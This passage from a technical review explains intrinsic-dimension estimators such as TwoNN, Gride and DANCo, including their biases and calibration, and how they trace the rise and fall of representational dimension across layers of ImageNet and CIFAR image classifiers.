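Suppose five images have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. Their natural logarithms are 0.0488, 0.0953, 0.0198, 0.1823 and 0.0770, which add up to 0.4232. The estimate is 5/0.4232, or about 11.8. The unbiased version gives 4/0.4232, or about 9.5. The ordinary mean of the five local estimates is 20.0, because the image with a ratio of 1.02 has a local estimate of about 50, which raises the mean.

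Five ratios are too few to estimate the dimension precisely. Denti and colleagues also derive a confidence interval, which at the 95% level runs from 3.8 to 24.2 here. With 500 ratios and an estimate of 100, it would run from about 92 to 109. The interval accounts only for the randomness of the sample and assumes that the model is correct.

Halving the logarithm of every ratio doubles the estimate: the five ratios become 1.025, 1.049, 1.010, 1.095 and 1.039, and the estimate becomes 23.6. Each ratio changes only slightly, but the estimate depends only on how far the ratios are from one. Anything that makes the distances to the two nearest neighbours more equal therefore raises the estimate, even if the manifold has not gained a dimension. How to interpret the measured rise depends largely on whether this happens in the early layers of a network.

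Under the model, the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$. A reported dimension can therefore be checked quickly, since it should be close to $\ln 2$ divided by the natural logarithm of the median ratio. In the example the median is 1.08, which gives a dimension of 9.0. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) uses the same expression to estimate dimension from a single ratio. The table lists the median ratio for several dimensions. Its last column gives the radius around the centre of a ball evenly filled with 500 points that encloses two of them on average.

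| True dimension | Median of $r_2/r_1$ | Radius enclosing two of 500 points, as a share of the ball's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 6% |
| 10 | 1.072 | 58% |
| 20 | 1.035 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.007 | 95% |

At a dimension of 100, typical of the peak in the ImageNet networks, the second neighbour is usually less than 1% farther away than the first.

### Fitting a line and discarding the largest ratios

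Facco and colleagues did not use the likelihood formula. If $F(\mu)$ is the share of ratios below $\mu$, the Pareto law gives $F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-d}$, and taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

$$-\ln\left(1-F(\mu)\right)=d\,\ln\mu.$$

Their procedure has four steps.

1. Find the two nearest neighbours of every point and compute $\mu_i=r_2/r_1$.
2. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest and give the $i$-th one the value $F=i/N$.
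3. Discard the largest 10% of the ratios.
4. Plot $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$ for the rest and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

The largest ratio has to be dropped in any case, because its $F$ is 1 and the fit would need the logarithm of zero. In the five-image example, fitting the other four gives a slope of 14.2, compared with 11.8 from the likelihood. The two methods agree more closely on larger samples that fit the model.

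The largest ratios usually come from outliers, points in such a sparse region that the density changes before the ball reaches a second neighbour. Facco and colleagues tested the effect of discarding them on datasets of 2,500 points:

| Dataset | True dimension | All ratios | Largest 10% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with opposite faces joined | 14 | 14.09 | 13.91 |
| Rolled-up sheet | 2 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
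| Cauchy data, with many extreme outliers | 20 | 6.05 | 22.16 |

Discarding hardly changes the estimate for well-behaved data, and it rescues the estimate when there are many outliers.

The values of $F$ have to be computed from the full set of ratios, before any are discarded. Removing the largest 10% and then applying the likelihood formula to the rest would overestimate the dimension by about a third, because the removed ratios contribute about a third of the sum of the logarithms.

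### The assumptions, and which of them activations violate

TwoNN assumes that the density of points is nearly constant out to the second neighbour, and the Levina-Bickel estimator assumes this out to the $k$-th. More images help by bringing neighbours closer together, but the number required grows exponentially with dimension, as Denti and colleagues point out. In an evenly filled 100-dimensional ball of 500 points, the second neighbour of the central point is about 95% of the way to the edge. Reducing that to 10% would take about $2\times10^{100}$ images. Where a network's intrinsic dimension peaks, the neighbourhood is therefore almost as wide as the whole cloud, and constant density across it is very unlikely. This is the most serious violation of the estimators' assumptions. It usually makes high estimates too low, which is why Ansuini and colleagues treat values above about 20 as lower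 bounds.

The estimate assumes that the points are independent draws from one distribution. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) acknowledges that nobody knows whether this holds for natural images. Collections of photographs can contain duplicates and several shots of the same scene. An exact duplicate makes $r_1$ zero and the ratio infinite, so duplicates should be removed first.

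Evenly spaced samples can instead make TwoNN overestimate the dimension. In a video of an object turning at a steady speed, the frames just before and after a given frame are almost equally far from it. The ratio of these two distances is close to one, so TwoNN gives a very high dimension even though the frames lie on a one-dimensional curve. With 20 neighbours, the Levina-Bickel estimator gives about 1.2 for evenly spaced points on a line, so it is worth running both estimators on rendered images or video.

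The estimate assumes that the ratios are independent, but two points can be each other's nearest neighbours and so share the same $r_1$. Activations always violate this assumption to some extent, but the effect on the estimate is small. Facco and colleagues obtained similar results from non-overlapping groups of three points, whose ratios are independent. Levina and Bickel simulated their own estimator and calculated its standard deviation as if all the local estimates were independent. The calculated value was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the actual one.

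Noise adds full dimensions to the estimate if it is as large as the distance between neighbours. When Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a curve in three-dimensional space and added noise to each coordinate, TwoNN gave a dimension of 2.99 instead of 1. A trained classifier adds no randomness when it processes an image, but grain and compression artefacts in the photographs affect the activations much as noise would.

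Levina and Bickel demonstrated the same sensitivity with five correlated Gaussian variables. Their estimate stayed near five until the correlation between the variables was very close to one, whereas the participation ratio falls to about 1.2 at a correlation of 0.9. An estimate based on neighbour distances counts a direction with little variance as a full dimension as long as the points are close enough together to resolve it, while the participation ratio gives that direction almost no weight.

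Pictures of an artificial face were used to test both methods on images. Only the lighting and two angles of the head vary, so the true dimension should be three. Levina and Bickel's method gave 4.3 and TwoNN gave 3.5. Both values are probably a little too high, because pictures that depend smoothly on three numbers form a set of at most three dimensions, however curved it is. Levina and Bickel called their value reasonable because a flat picture shows only one side of the face, so it takes several basic views to represent all the poses. This argument applies better to a count of linear directions than to intrinsic dimension.

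### Choosing the number of neighbours

Using more neighbours reduces the random error. With harmonic averaging, the standard deviation is about $d/\sqrt{N(k-1)}$, ignoring the overlap between neighbourhoods. For 500 images, this is 4.5% of the dimension with two neighbours and 1% with 20. But using more neighbours also requires the density to be constant over a larger region, which is hard to justify when even the second neighbour is far away. For layers with a high estimated dimension, the assumptions are therefore a greater concern than the random error, which favours TwoNN. Other methods use more of the neighbourhood. Gride uses ratios of distances to more distant neighbours, and DANCo combines the distances to neighbours with the angles between them.

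### Computing time and software

Nearly all the computation goes into finding the neighbours. A direct search compares every pair of images across every unit, so the time grows with the number of units and with the square of the number of images. Ansuini and colleagues report that TwoNN takes a few seconds on a desktop computer for about 10,000 points with 100,000 coordinates each. Doimo (2022), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, timed several estimators on 50,000 small images using a 12-core processor. TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator took about two minutes, and DANCo took 19 minutes.

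The table of inner products used to compute the participation ratio also gives the distances. If $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the activations for images $i$ and $j$, the squared distance between them is $K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$. One pass through a layer is therefore enough for both measures. The subtraction can magnify rounding errors, and even small errors matter when typical ratios of neighbour distances are 1.007, so double precision is advisable. Memory is often a tighter limit than computing time. In single precision, the activations of 500 images in the VGG-16 layer with 802,816 units take up 1.6 gigabytes, and those of 10,000 images would need 32 gigabytes.

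Ansuini and colleagues have published the code for their measurements. Doimo contributed the dimension estimators in the Python package DADApy, which include TwoNN and Gride. Another Python package, scikit-dimension, offers a broad collection of estimators. The R package intrinsicDimension, available on R-universe, includes maximum-likelihood methods and can generate test data of known dimension. Comparing results from different packages requires knowing whether each one uses the likelihood formula or the line fit, what fraction of the ratios it discards, and how it averages local estimates.

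## Checking an estimate for bias, noise and scale

TwoNN returns an estimate for any set of points, even one that badly violates its assumptions. The main ways to check the estimate are to repeat it on smaller samples, repeat it with more distant neighbours, and run the same code on artificial data of known dimension.

### Repeating the estimate on smaller samples

Facco and colleagues proposed running TwoNN on the full dataset, then on a random half of it, a quarter, and so on. Neighbours are farther apart when there are fewer points, so each halving gives an estimate of the dimension at a larger scale. One then looks for a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate barely changes. If noise dominates at short range, the estimate starts too high, falls as the sample shrinks, and levels off only when the distance between neighbours is much larger than the size of the noise.

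Doimo shows how the effect of noise on an estimate depends on scale, using 20,000 points along a spiral in a plane. The spiral has a true dimension of one, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ was added to both coordinates. When the average distance to the two nearest neighbours was below $\sigma$, TwoNN gave a dimension of two, because at that range the noise spreads the points in every direction of the plane. The estimate settled at one only when neighbours were about $10\sigma$ apart.

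Estimates from smaller samples also have larger random errors. The standard deviation of a TwoNN estimate rises from about 4.5% of the dimension with 500 images to about 13% with 62. A small difference in the estimate between subsets can therefore be due to chance, so averaging over several random subsets of each size helps.

A more serious problem arises at the peak of the profile, where the dimension is high and removing points barely changes the distance between neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, halving the number of points multiplies the typical neighbour distance by $2^{1/d}$. Going from 500 images to 62 makes neighbours 2.8 times as far apart in two dimensions, but only 2% farther apart in 100 dimensions. The estimate may then look stable because the scale has hardly changed, so a plateau at a high dimension is weak evidence that the estimate is stable across scales.

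The lack of a plateau is also ambiguous, because both noise and a high true dimension make the estimate rise as images are added. With a high true dimension, the estimate starts too low, and the error shrinks slowly as more images fill the space. When Huang and colleagues ran TwoNN on a benchmark of 24 artificial datasets, the average error was 15.5% with 625 points and still 10.8% with 5,000. One way to tell the two causes apart is to repeat the halving on noise-free artificial data of similar dimension. If that estimate falls by the same amount, noise isn't needed to explain the fall in the original estimate.

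Some methods extrapolate instead of looking for a plateau. GeoMLE, which Doimo describes, computes the Levina-Bickel estimate on 20 random subsets, fits a quadratic curve to the estimates as a function of average neighbour distance, and takes the curve's value at distance zero. This can correct for uneven density, but with noisy data it extrapolates towards the small scales where noise dominates.

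### Using more distant neighbours

Gride (generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator) changes the scale without discarding any points. Denti and colleagues developed it by extending TwoNN from the first two neighbours to any two neighbours, the $k_1$-th and the $k_2$-th.

The derivation follows the one for TwoNN. The ball out to neighbour $k_1$ consists of $k_1$ successive layers, each ending at the next neighbour, and their volumes are independent and exponentially distributed. The shell between neighbours $k_1$ and $k_2$ consists of another $k_2-k_1$ such layers. If $\mu=r_{k_2}/r_{k_1}$, the shell's volume divided by the ball's is $\mu^d-1$, and the density of points cancels as before. The resulting law is

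$$f(\mu)=\frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k_2-k_1-1}}{B(k_2-k_1,\,k_1)\;\mu^{\,d(k_2-1)+1}},\qquad \mu>1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which here is just a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With $k_1=1$ and $k_2=2$, this becomes the Pareto law of TwoNN.

No formula gives the most likely $d$ directly, but the likelihood has a single maximum, which a computer finds in a fraction of a second. For a quick check by hand, one can use the average logarithm of the ratio, which under the model is

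$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{1}{k_1}+\frac{1}{k_1+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{k_2-1}\right).$$

For neighbours 5 and 10 the bracketed term is 0.746, so dividing 0.746 by the average logarithm of the distance ratio gives a rough estimate of the dimension. If we ignore the overlap between neighbourhoods, the random error is a little under half that of TwoNN.

To see how the estimate changes with scale, one doubles both neighbour orders repeatedly, from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4, then 4 and 8, and looks for a plateau. On the noisy spiral, this reached the right answer at a smaller scale than shrinking the sample did. Gride already favoured one dimension over two when neighbours were about $3\sigma$ apart, while TwoNN on smaller samples still favoured two at about $4\sigma$. This is because some points in a small sample still happen to have two very close neighbours, whereas the distance to, say, the sixteenth neighbour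 varies much less from point to point.

An estimate that falls as the orders increase and then levels off suggests noise at short range, while one that keeps changing at large orders suggests curvature or uneven density, since Gride requires constant density out to neighbour $k_2$. In 100 dimensions, though, this check has the same weakness as shrinking the sample, because the distances it covers are almost the same. If 500 points evenly fill a ball, the second neighbour of the centre is about 95% of the way to the edge and the sixty-fourth about 98%.

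### Calibrating on data of known dimension

Both checks compare an estimator with itself, so neither can reveal an error that is the same at every scale. For that, one needs points from a shape of known dimension, in the same number as the images. Huang and colleagues included cubes of four dimensions in their benchmark, with 2,500 points in each:

| True dimension | TwoNN | Levina-Bickel | TwoNN shortfall |
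|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 9% |
| 17 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 16% |
| 24 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 22% |
| 70 | 40.2 | 35.7 | 43% |

In these results, the shortfall is already noticeable at 10 and grows steadily, with no threshold at 20, although Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds.

Schulte and Rügamer extended the test to much higher dimensions, using 5,000 points spread evenly through a ball and 20 datasets for each dimension. The TwoNN and Levina-Bickel estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension increased, and changing the number of neighbours did not remove the bias. In a separate test, they kept the true dimension at 50 and placed the ball in spaces with more and more coordinates. The estimates were always too low but hardly changed. The number of units in a layer therefore has little effect on the estimate by itself, at least without noise.

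Such a table can be used to infer a true dimension of 70 from an estimate of 40 only if the activations are distributed like the artificial data. Two other datasets in the benchmark have a true dimension of 20, but TwoNN gave 17.0 for one and 15.5 for the other. On a third, with a true dimension of 10, it gave 6.4.

Noise can instead make an estimate too high. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested TwoNN before using it on the activations of small networks. The test data were spheres of dimension one to eight in a 32-dimensional space, with 500 points each and noise of 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18, and gave 18.7 for a true dimension of one. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly drew no conclusions from the dimension estimates.

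Adly attributes the failure to the small sample, the curvature and the large number of coordinates, but noise is probably the main cause. If the one-dimensional sphere is a circle of radius one and the noise applies to every coordinate, 500 points lie about 0.013 apart along the circle, while the noise moves each of them by about 0.28. The distances between neighbours then come almost entirely from noise. Noise also explains why the number of coordinates mattered here but not in Schulte and Rügamer's test, since each extra coordinate adds more of it.

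Evenly spaced points, such as the frames of a steady video, also make TwoNN overestimate the dimension. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space. The TwoNN estimate grew without limit as they added points. The Levina-Bickel estimate was also wrong, but an estimate based on the minimum spanning tree converged to the correct value of 1. This tree is the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points, and for $n$ random points on a $d$-dimensional manifold its length grows as $n^{(d-1)/d}$. If a plot of log length against log $n$ for samples of increasing size has slope $m$, the dimension is $1/(1-m)$. On a curve, extra points barely lengthen the tree, so the slope is near 0 and the estimated dimension is near 1.

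The helix test has little relevance to ordinary photographs, because they are not evenly spaced. High dimensions also remain hard to estimate with the spanning tree. A dimension of 100 corresponds to a slope of 0.99, so an error of only 0.005 in the slope would change the estimate to 67 or 200.

A useful calibration for a network layer therefore uses as many data points as there are images and includes a plausible amount of noise. Tests on clean data alone would suggest that TwoNN always underestimates the dimension.

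### DANCo: adding angles and simulated references

DANCo (Dimensionality from Angle and Norm Concentration) builds the calibration into the estimator. It also uses the angles between neighbours. The angle between two random directions in a $d$-dimensional space averages 90°, and its spread shrinks as $d$ grows, from about 18° in 10 dimensions to about 6° in 100.

1. For each point, find the nearest neighbours and divide the distance to the first by the distance to the last. Then measure the angle at the point between each pair of neighbours. The version that Huang and colleagues tested uses ten neighbours for the angles, which gives 45 angles per point, and the eleventh for the distance ratio.
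2. Summarize the distance ratios by a raw dimension estimate, and the angles by their average and their concentration, which measures how tightly they cluster.
3. For each candidate dimension, scatter the same number of points evenly through a ball of that dimension and compute the same three numbers.
4. Choose the candidate whose numbers fit best. The misfit is the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, one for distances and one for angles.

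Because the simulated ball has as many points as the data, a shortage of points distorts both in much the same way, and the distortion largely cancels. DANCo estimated the dimension of the 70-dimensional cube at 70.6, while TwoNN estimated it at 40.2. DANCo's average error over the whole benchmark was 6.3%, compared with 11.1% for TwoNN and 18.8% for Levina-Bickel. Its accuracy still depends on the data resembling an evenly filled ball. DANCo matched TwoNN's estimate of 6.4 for the dataset of dimension 10, and it gave 17.3 for one of dimension 12.

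One of the two changes Huang and colleagues made to DANCo was to replace its distance ratio, which depends on the very nearest neighbour, with the Gride ratio of the distances to neighbours 5 and 10. On clean data, this raised the average error from 6.8% to 9.4%. When they added noise that typically changed the distance between two points by 40% of the usual distance to the tenth neighbour, the Gride version had an error of 17.6%, compared with 27.7% for the original. Widening the neighbourhood from 5 to 20 neighbours raised the Gride version's error from 7.4% to 16.8% on 2,500 clean points.

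The other revision concerns the average angle. Close to a point on a manifold it should be 90°, but with few points in many dimensions all the points are about equally far apart. Any three then form a nearly equilateral triangle, and the average angle approaches 60°. It drops further if the points lie at different distances from the centre of the cloud. Huang and colleagues call this distance a point's amplitude, and in photographs it varies partly because contrast does. Points of low amplitude are closer to everything else, so they are more often chosen as neighbours. If two neighbours of a point have amplitudes $a$ and $b$ times the point's own, the angle between them tends towards a value given by

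$$\cos\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+a^2)(1+b^2)}}.$$

Equal amplitudes give 60°. If both neighbours have half the amplitude of the point, the angle is 37°.

No simulated ball has angles like these, so the original method adds a penalty for the mismatch at every candidate dimension. The penalty is larger for higher dimensions, where the simulated angles are more tightly clustered, and this lowers the estimate. Huang and colleagues call the original matching Full. Their alternative, Profiled, ignores the average angle and compares only how tightly the angles are clustered.

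They tested both on 2,500 points of dimension 70, multiplying each point by a random amplitude. This leaves the true dimension unchanged. The table gives the estimates with DANCo's original distance ratio:

| Standard deviation of log amplitude | Distances only | Full | Profiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 64.4 |
| 0.15 | 64.6 | 35.9 | 62.5 |
| 0.25 | 71.2 | 22.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.35 | 84.5 | 18.1 | 73.7 |

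Dividing each point by its known amplitude raised the Full estimate from 22.8 back to 71.9, so the amplitudes alone had caused the error. The amplitude variation in 17 classes of real images falls roughly within the range of this test. In the column for distances only, the estimate rises by 30% while the true dimension stays the same. A layer that makes images differ more in overall activation could therefore raise a distance-based estimate without adding any dimensions.

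Photographs show a similar pattern. For the pixels of ImageNet koalas, the Full estimate was 24.9 and the Profiled estimate was 45.0. After Huang and colleagues gave every image the same average brightness and contrast, the estimates were 72.2 and 70.0. Their agreement suggests that the angles now match the simulations, but both estimates are far higher than before. For handwritten digits, whose angles already match the simulations, the two estimates agreed without this adjustment.

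### The same layers under different estimators

Huang and colleagues then measured four trained networks, using seven ImageNet categories and three samples of 500 images from each. TwoNN, Levina-Bickel and the Profiled version with Gride ratios all rose over the early layers and fell towards the output. The Profiled curve peaked 22–24% of the way through AlexNet and VGG-16, and 43–47% of the way through the two ResNets. The next table compares the Full and Profiled versions, both with Gride ratios, at that peak and at the output:

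| Network | Full, at peak | Profiled, at peak | Full, at output | Profiled, at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17 | 115 | 22 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 197 | 18 | 20 |
| ResNet-18 | 37 | 248 | 29 | 33 |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 245 | 24 | 31 |

The two versions use the same activations, neighbours and simulated references, and differ only in whether they take the average angle into account. This changes the estimate by a factor of about 7 to 11 at the peak, but very little at the output.

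The Full version does not reproduce the fall in every network. In AlexNet it gives a lower dimension at the supposed peak than at the output, and in VGG-16 it gives the same value at both. The typical average angle in these layers was between 45° and 63°, whereas the simulated references ranged from 64° to 82°, and the mismatch was much larger at the peak than at the output. Full failed on the artificial data in this same situation, so there is good reason to distrust its estimates here.

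The Profiled values may still be wrong. The amplitude test used 2,500 points and a dimension of 70, and estimating a dimension near 250 from 500 images is much harder. In one ResNet-18 sample, the Profiled estimate was 400, the highest candidate allowed.

Even the position of the peak can depend on the method. In AlexNet, the Profiled version peaked at the second pooling layer, while TwoNN gave a higher value at the first pooling layer (69.1) than at the second (65.3). That difference is not much larger than the random error of a single 500-image estimate.

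### What can be compared

An absolute value is credible only where different methods agree and the calibration error is small, which in these networks means near the output. Even there, the precision is modest. In AlexNet, Full and Profiled both gave 22, but TwoNN gave 17. At the peak, the available methods gave 17, 65 and 115 for the same AlexNet layer, and no calibration yet shows which is closest to the true value.

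The estimated size of a rise is not much more reliable than the estimated height of a peak. On the cubes, TwoNN estimates an increase from 10 to 70 dimensions as one from 9.1 to 40.2, so a sevenfold increase looks like a 4.4-fold one. Showing that one network expands the dimension twice as much as another requires calibrating the estimator in the range where both peaks lie.

The order of two layers' estimated dimensions is more robust, provided that the estimates use the same images and settings and differ by clearly more than the random error. This order carries over to the true dimensions only if the bias is similar in both layers. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the bias cannot be similar, since the true dimension never increases through such a network.

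The overall rise and fall is the best-supported result, because it recurs across networks, image categories and three estimators. But the estimators are not independent, since all three rely on ratios of neighbour distances. Anything that brings those ratios closer to one in the early layers would raise all three curves.

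## Measuring the profile across layers

Measuring a profile requires choosing a network, a set of images and the layers to record. The two 2019 studies made these choices differently, and reruns in 2026 reproduced the better-known set of curves.

### A network retrained on 40 objects

Ansuini and colleagues started with a VGG-16 network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They replaced its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers with new ones that had random weights, and trained only these on a different set of pictures. Neuroscientists had created the set, 1,440 computer-rendered pictures, for a study of visual cortex in rats. It showed 40 objects in 36 views each, which varied in rotation, position and size. The new layers were trained on 30 views of each object. After 15 passes through the training pictures, the network recognised the object in about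 88% of the remaining views.

When the pictures of all 40 objects were measured together, the TwoNN estimate rose steeply from the pixels to the first pooling layer and fell at every later layer measured. The first four pooling layers come before the retrained part of the network and kept their ImageNet weights, so the rise and the first part of the fall occurred in layers that had never been trained on these objects. If the early layers of a fine-tuned network stay frozen, the early part of its profile describes the original network's response to the new images.

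To check whether they had enough images, they split the set into as many as 20 parts, estimated the dimension of each part and averaged the results. The estimates were stable over a wide range of sample sizes. However, they plotted this check only for the fifth pooling layer and the three layers after it, where the estimates lay roughly between 5 and 12. Estimates stabilize most easily at such low dimensions, so the check gives little support to the value at the peak.

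A conference reviewer of Ansuini and colleagues' paper raised a related worry about hubs, a known problem in high-dimensional data. Hubs are points that are the nearest neighbour of unusually many others. In the final version, Ansuini and colleagues argue that discarding most of the pictures would also remove the hubs, so if the estimate stays stable, hubs have little effect on it. This argument is reasonable for the late layers, but hubs are most likely at the peak. The reviewer also pointed out that the paper introducing TwoNN had not tested it on data with more than about 5,000 coordinates. The answer to this point is stronger, because the estimator was about as accurate as before on artificial data of known dimension with 100,000 coordinates.

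The error bars in this experiment understate the sampling error. They show the standard deviation over 20 random subsamples, each containing 90% of the pictures, so any two subsamples share most of their pictures and give similar estimates. For a simple average, the spread among such subsamples is only about a third of the true sampling error, and the same is roughly true of TwoNN, which averages logarithms.

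### Fourteen ImageNet networks

The best-known curves come from Ansuini and colleagues, who used fourteen networks already trained on ImageNet. One was AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. Eight were VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, and four of these used batch normalization, a step that rescales activations to keep training stable. The other five were ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, in which shortcuts add the input of a group of layers to its output.

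This time they measured each category separately. For every layer, they drew 450 of a category's 500 images five times, estimated the dimensionality from each draw, averaged the five estimates, and then averaged over the seven categories. The categories were all animals (koalas, a kind of butterfly and five breeds of dog), so the average may not hold for buildings or tools.

Huang and colleagues used copies of these image sets that contain only pictures of a single object. The categories in these copies have between 547 and 947 images, so the choice of 500 was close to the limit. ImageNet's validation set, which networks do not train on, has only 50 images per category. A measurement of this kind therefore has to use training images, which the late layers may represent differently from new ones.

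In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimated dimensionality peaked at about 100 to 120, at a relative depth between 0.2 and 0.4. That range covers layers 2 to 4 in an 11-layer network and layers 30 to 61 in a 152-layer network, so the peak's relative depth is much more consistent across networks than its layer number. The rising parts of the networks' curves also largely overlapped.

The agreement in peak height is less convincing than the agreement in peak position, because TwoNN underestimates high dimensions by a growing amount. This compresses different true values into a narrower range, so some of the agreement in height may come from the estimator.

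AlexNet was the exception, with a lower peak. Huang and colleagues give its TwoNN values layer by layer, as medians over the same seven categories, and report that they closely match the 2019 curve:

| Stage of AlexNet | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 29.7 |
| First pooling layer | 69.1 |
| Second pooling layer | 65.3 |
| Third pooling layer | 38.6 |
| First fully connected layer | 28.0 |
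| Second fully connected layer | 21.7 |
| Output | 17.2 |

The dimensionality estimate in AlexNet rises to 2.3 times its value at the input. This rise is weak only compared with those in the other networks, where the estimate peaks at 100 to 120. All the networks receive the same photographs, so those peaks are 3.4 to 4 times the input value.

Averaging over seven categories could produce a smooth hump even if the individual curves were unrelated. When a reviewer asked about this, Ansuini and colleagues added the separate curves for AlexNet, which all followed much the same course. Schulte and Rügamer later repeated the 2019 design, using seven categories of 500 images and the same publicly available networks, and found the same rise and fall. They also plotted the categories separately for VGG-16 and two ResNets, and the estimates rose in every network. However, they proved that this rise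 in the estimates cannot reflect a rise in true dimension.

These reruns show that the calculation is reproducible. They are weaker evidence about other images, because they used the same categories and the same trained networks. The repeated samples within a rerun are not very independent either, because any two samples of 500 koalas from a set of 547 share at least 453 images.

### Where exactly the peak lies

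Relative depth depends on what counts as a layer. Ansuini and colleagues left out batch normalization layers. Huang and colleagues counted convolutional layers, fully connected layers and one final pooling step. AlexNet has nine layers under Huang's rule, and two of them come before the second pooling layer, so that pooling layer has a relative depth of 2/9, or 22%. Counting the three max-pooling layers instead of the final pooling step would make it layer 4 of 11, or 36%. Two papers could therefore report positions for the same peak that differ by 14 percentage points.

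The spacing of the measured layers also affects where the peak appears and how high it looks. Huang and colleagues recorded activations at the end of each of ResNet-18's four stages and found the peak at the end of the second, at a relative depth of 47% by their count. The first and third stages end at 26% and 68%, and the full curve could peak anywhere between those depths, so this result doesn't conflict with a peak below 40%. Widely spaced measurements can also make the peak look lower than it is, because they may miss the highest layer.

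### Small images and a second kind of estimator

Recanatesi and colleagues trained two networks. One classified Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with 91% accuracy on new pictures. The other was a ResNet that classified CIFAR-10, which consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 87.6% accuracy. Both collections have ten categories. They estimated the dimensionality separately for each category, averaged the ten estimates, and used the differences between them to calculate a confidence interval.

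Alongside TwoNN, they used a method based on graph distances, which works at a much larger scale:

1. Link every point to its 20 nearest neighbours.
2. Define the distance between two points as the length of the shortest route along these links. On a curved manifold, this approximates the distance along the surface instead of the straight line through the surrounding space.
3. Plot the distribution of all these distances and find the most common one. Keep the part of the distribution from one standard deviation below it to half a standard deviation above it.
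4. Compare this part with the same part for points spread over spheres of different dimensions, and choose the dimension that fits best.

The method works because distances between random points become more nearly equal as the dimension grows, which narrows their distribution. In both networks, its estimates and TwoNN's rose over the early layers and fell over the later ones. This agreement is better evidence than agreement between two estimators that both use ratios of nearest-neighbour distances, because this method does not use them. The two methods are still not fully independent, since a layer that makes all the distances between images more equal would raise both estimates.

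Recanatesi and colleagues succeeded only in part in keeping the layer widths constant:

| Network | Number of units, from the input to the output |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST network | 784; 25,088; 6,272; 1,568; 288; 64; 10 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 3,072; 16,384; 8,192; 4,096; 64; 10 |

The width still increases 32-fold at the first step in one network and about fivefold in the other, then shrinks, much like the profile. Doubling the width of the layers is therefore a more convincing test, and it hardly changed the estimates. Training the ResNet on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 instead of the ten of CIFAR-10 didn't raise the estimates significantly either.

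The separate steps within a layer can also change the estimated dimensionality. The ReLU raised it by 16% on average, with an uncertainty of 19 percentage points across networks and categories. Recording some layers before the ReLU and others after it could add a zigzag of about 16% to the curve. Early convolutions tended to raise the estimate. In the later layers, most of the reduction came from the weighted sums before the ReLU.

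### Why the two studies found different heights

Recanatesi and colleagues report values on the order of ten, while the peaks in the large ImageNet networks were above 100. Both teams used TwoNN and measured one category at a time, so the choice of estimator can't explain the gap.

The input images explain only part of the tenfold difference. On raw pixels, Huang and colleagues obtained TwoNN estimates of about 26 for two CIFAR-10 categories, and 31 and 36 for two ImageNet categories, so the ImageNet values are only about 30% higher on average. The true gap between the inputs is probably slightly larger, because the CIFAR-10 samples had 5,000 images per category, compared with about 600 for ImageNet, and a larger sample usually raises the estimate.

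Most of the difference must arise inside the networks. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 one, so it contains far more fine detail for early layers to pick out. The large networks also have to separate 1,000 categories, including many similar breeds of dog. Either could produce a higher peak, but the two studies differ in images, resolution, architecture and task, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. It does show that a peak of 100 is not typical of convolutional networks.

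### ResNet-152 with 90,000 images

These estimates used only 450 images each. Doimo measured ResNet-152 on 90,000 training images, 300 from each of 300 ImageNet categories, and the estimate still rose and fell.

The measurement covered eight stages: the pixels, layers 1, 10, 34, 142 and 151, the final pooling layer, and the output, counted here as layer 153. The estimate was highest at layer 34, a relative depth of 0.22. This agrees with the 2019 range, but the nearest measured layers on either side are 10 and 142, so the real peak could lie anywhere between them. The estimate rises between layers 10 and 34 even though the number of units halves.

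Doimo checked each layer at several scales by running TwoNN on smaller and smaller samples, down to about 350 images, and by running Gride on all the images with more and more distant neighbours, from the first and second to the 256th and 512th. Both methods gave similar values, which fell as the neighbourhoods grew, and fell most where the dimension was high. The measured height of the peak therefore depends on the scale. At layer 34, the TwoNN estimates were less stable than those from Gride. For the summary curve, Doimo used the second and fourth neighbours for Gride and half the images for TwoNN at every layer.

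The estimated dimension can fall with increasing scale even without noise. For 32,000 noise-free points spread evenly through a 50-dimensional cube, Doimo estimated a dimension of 34 from the two nearest neighbours and 30 from the 16th and 32nd. For a two-dimensional square, the corresponding estimates were 1.97 and 1.98.

More images would not solve the problem, because in 100 dimensions, using 90,000 images instead of 450 brings the nearest neighbours only about 5% closer. One of the 2019 reviewers suggested that real objects can vary in infinitely many ways, so any finite estimate reflects the variations that a given sample can resolve, which would mean the peak has no single correct height.

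### One category or many

The 90,000 images also mix categories, unlike the 2019 samples, so the meaning of the estimate changes from layer to layer. Doimo found that in ResNet-152 the images form no separate clusters at layer 34. They form two clusters, animals and objects, at about layer 97, and clusters for individual categories appear only around layer 140.

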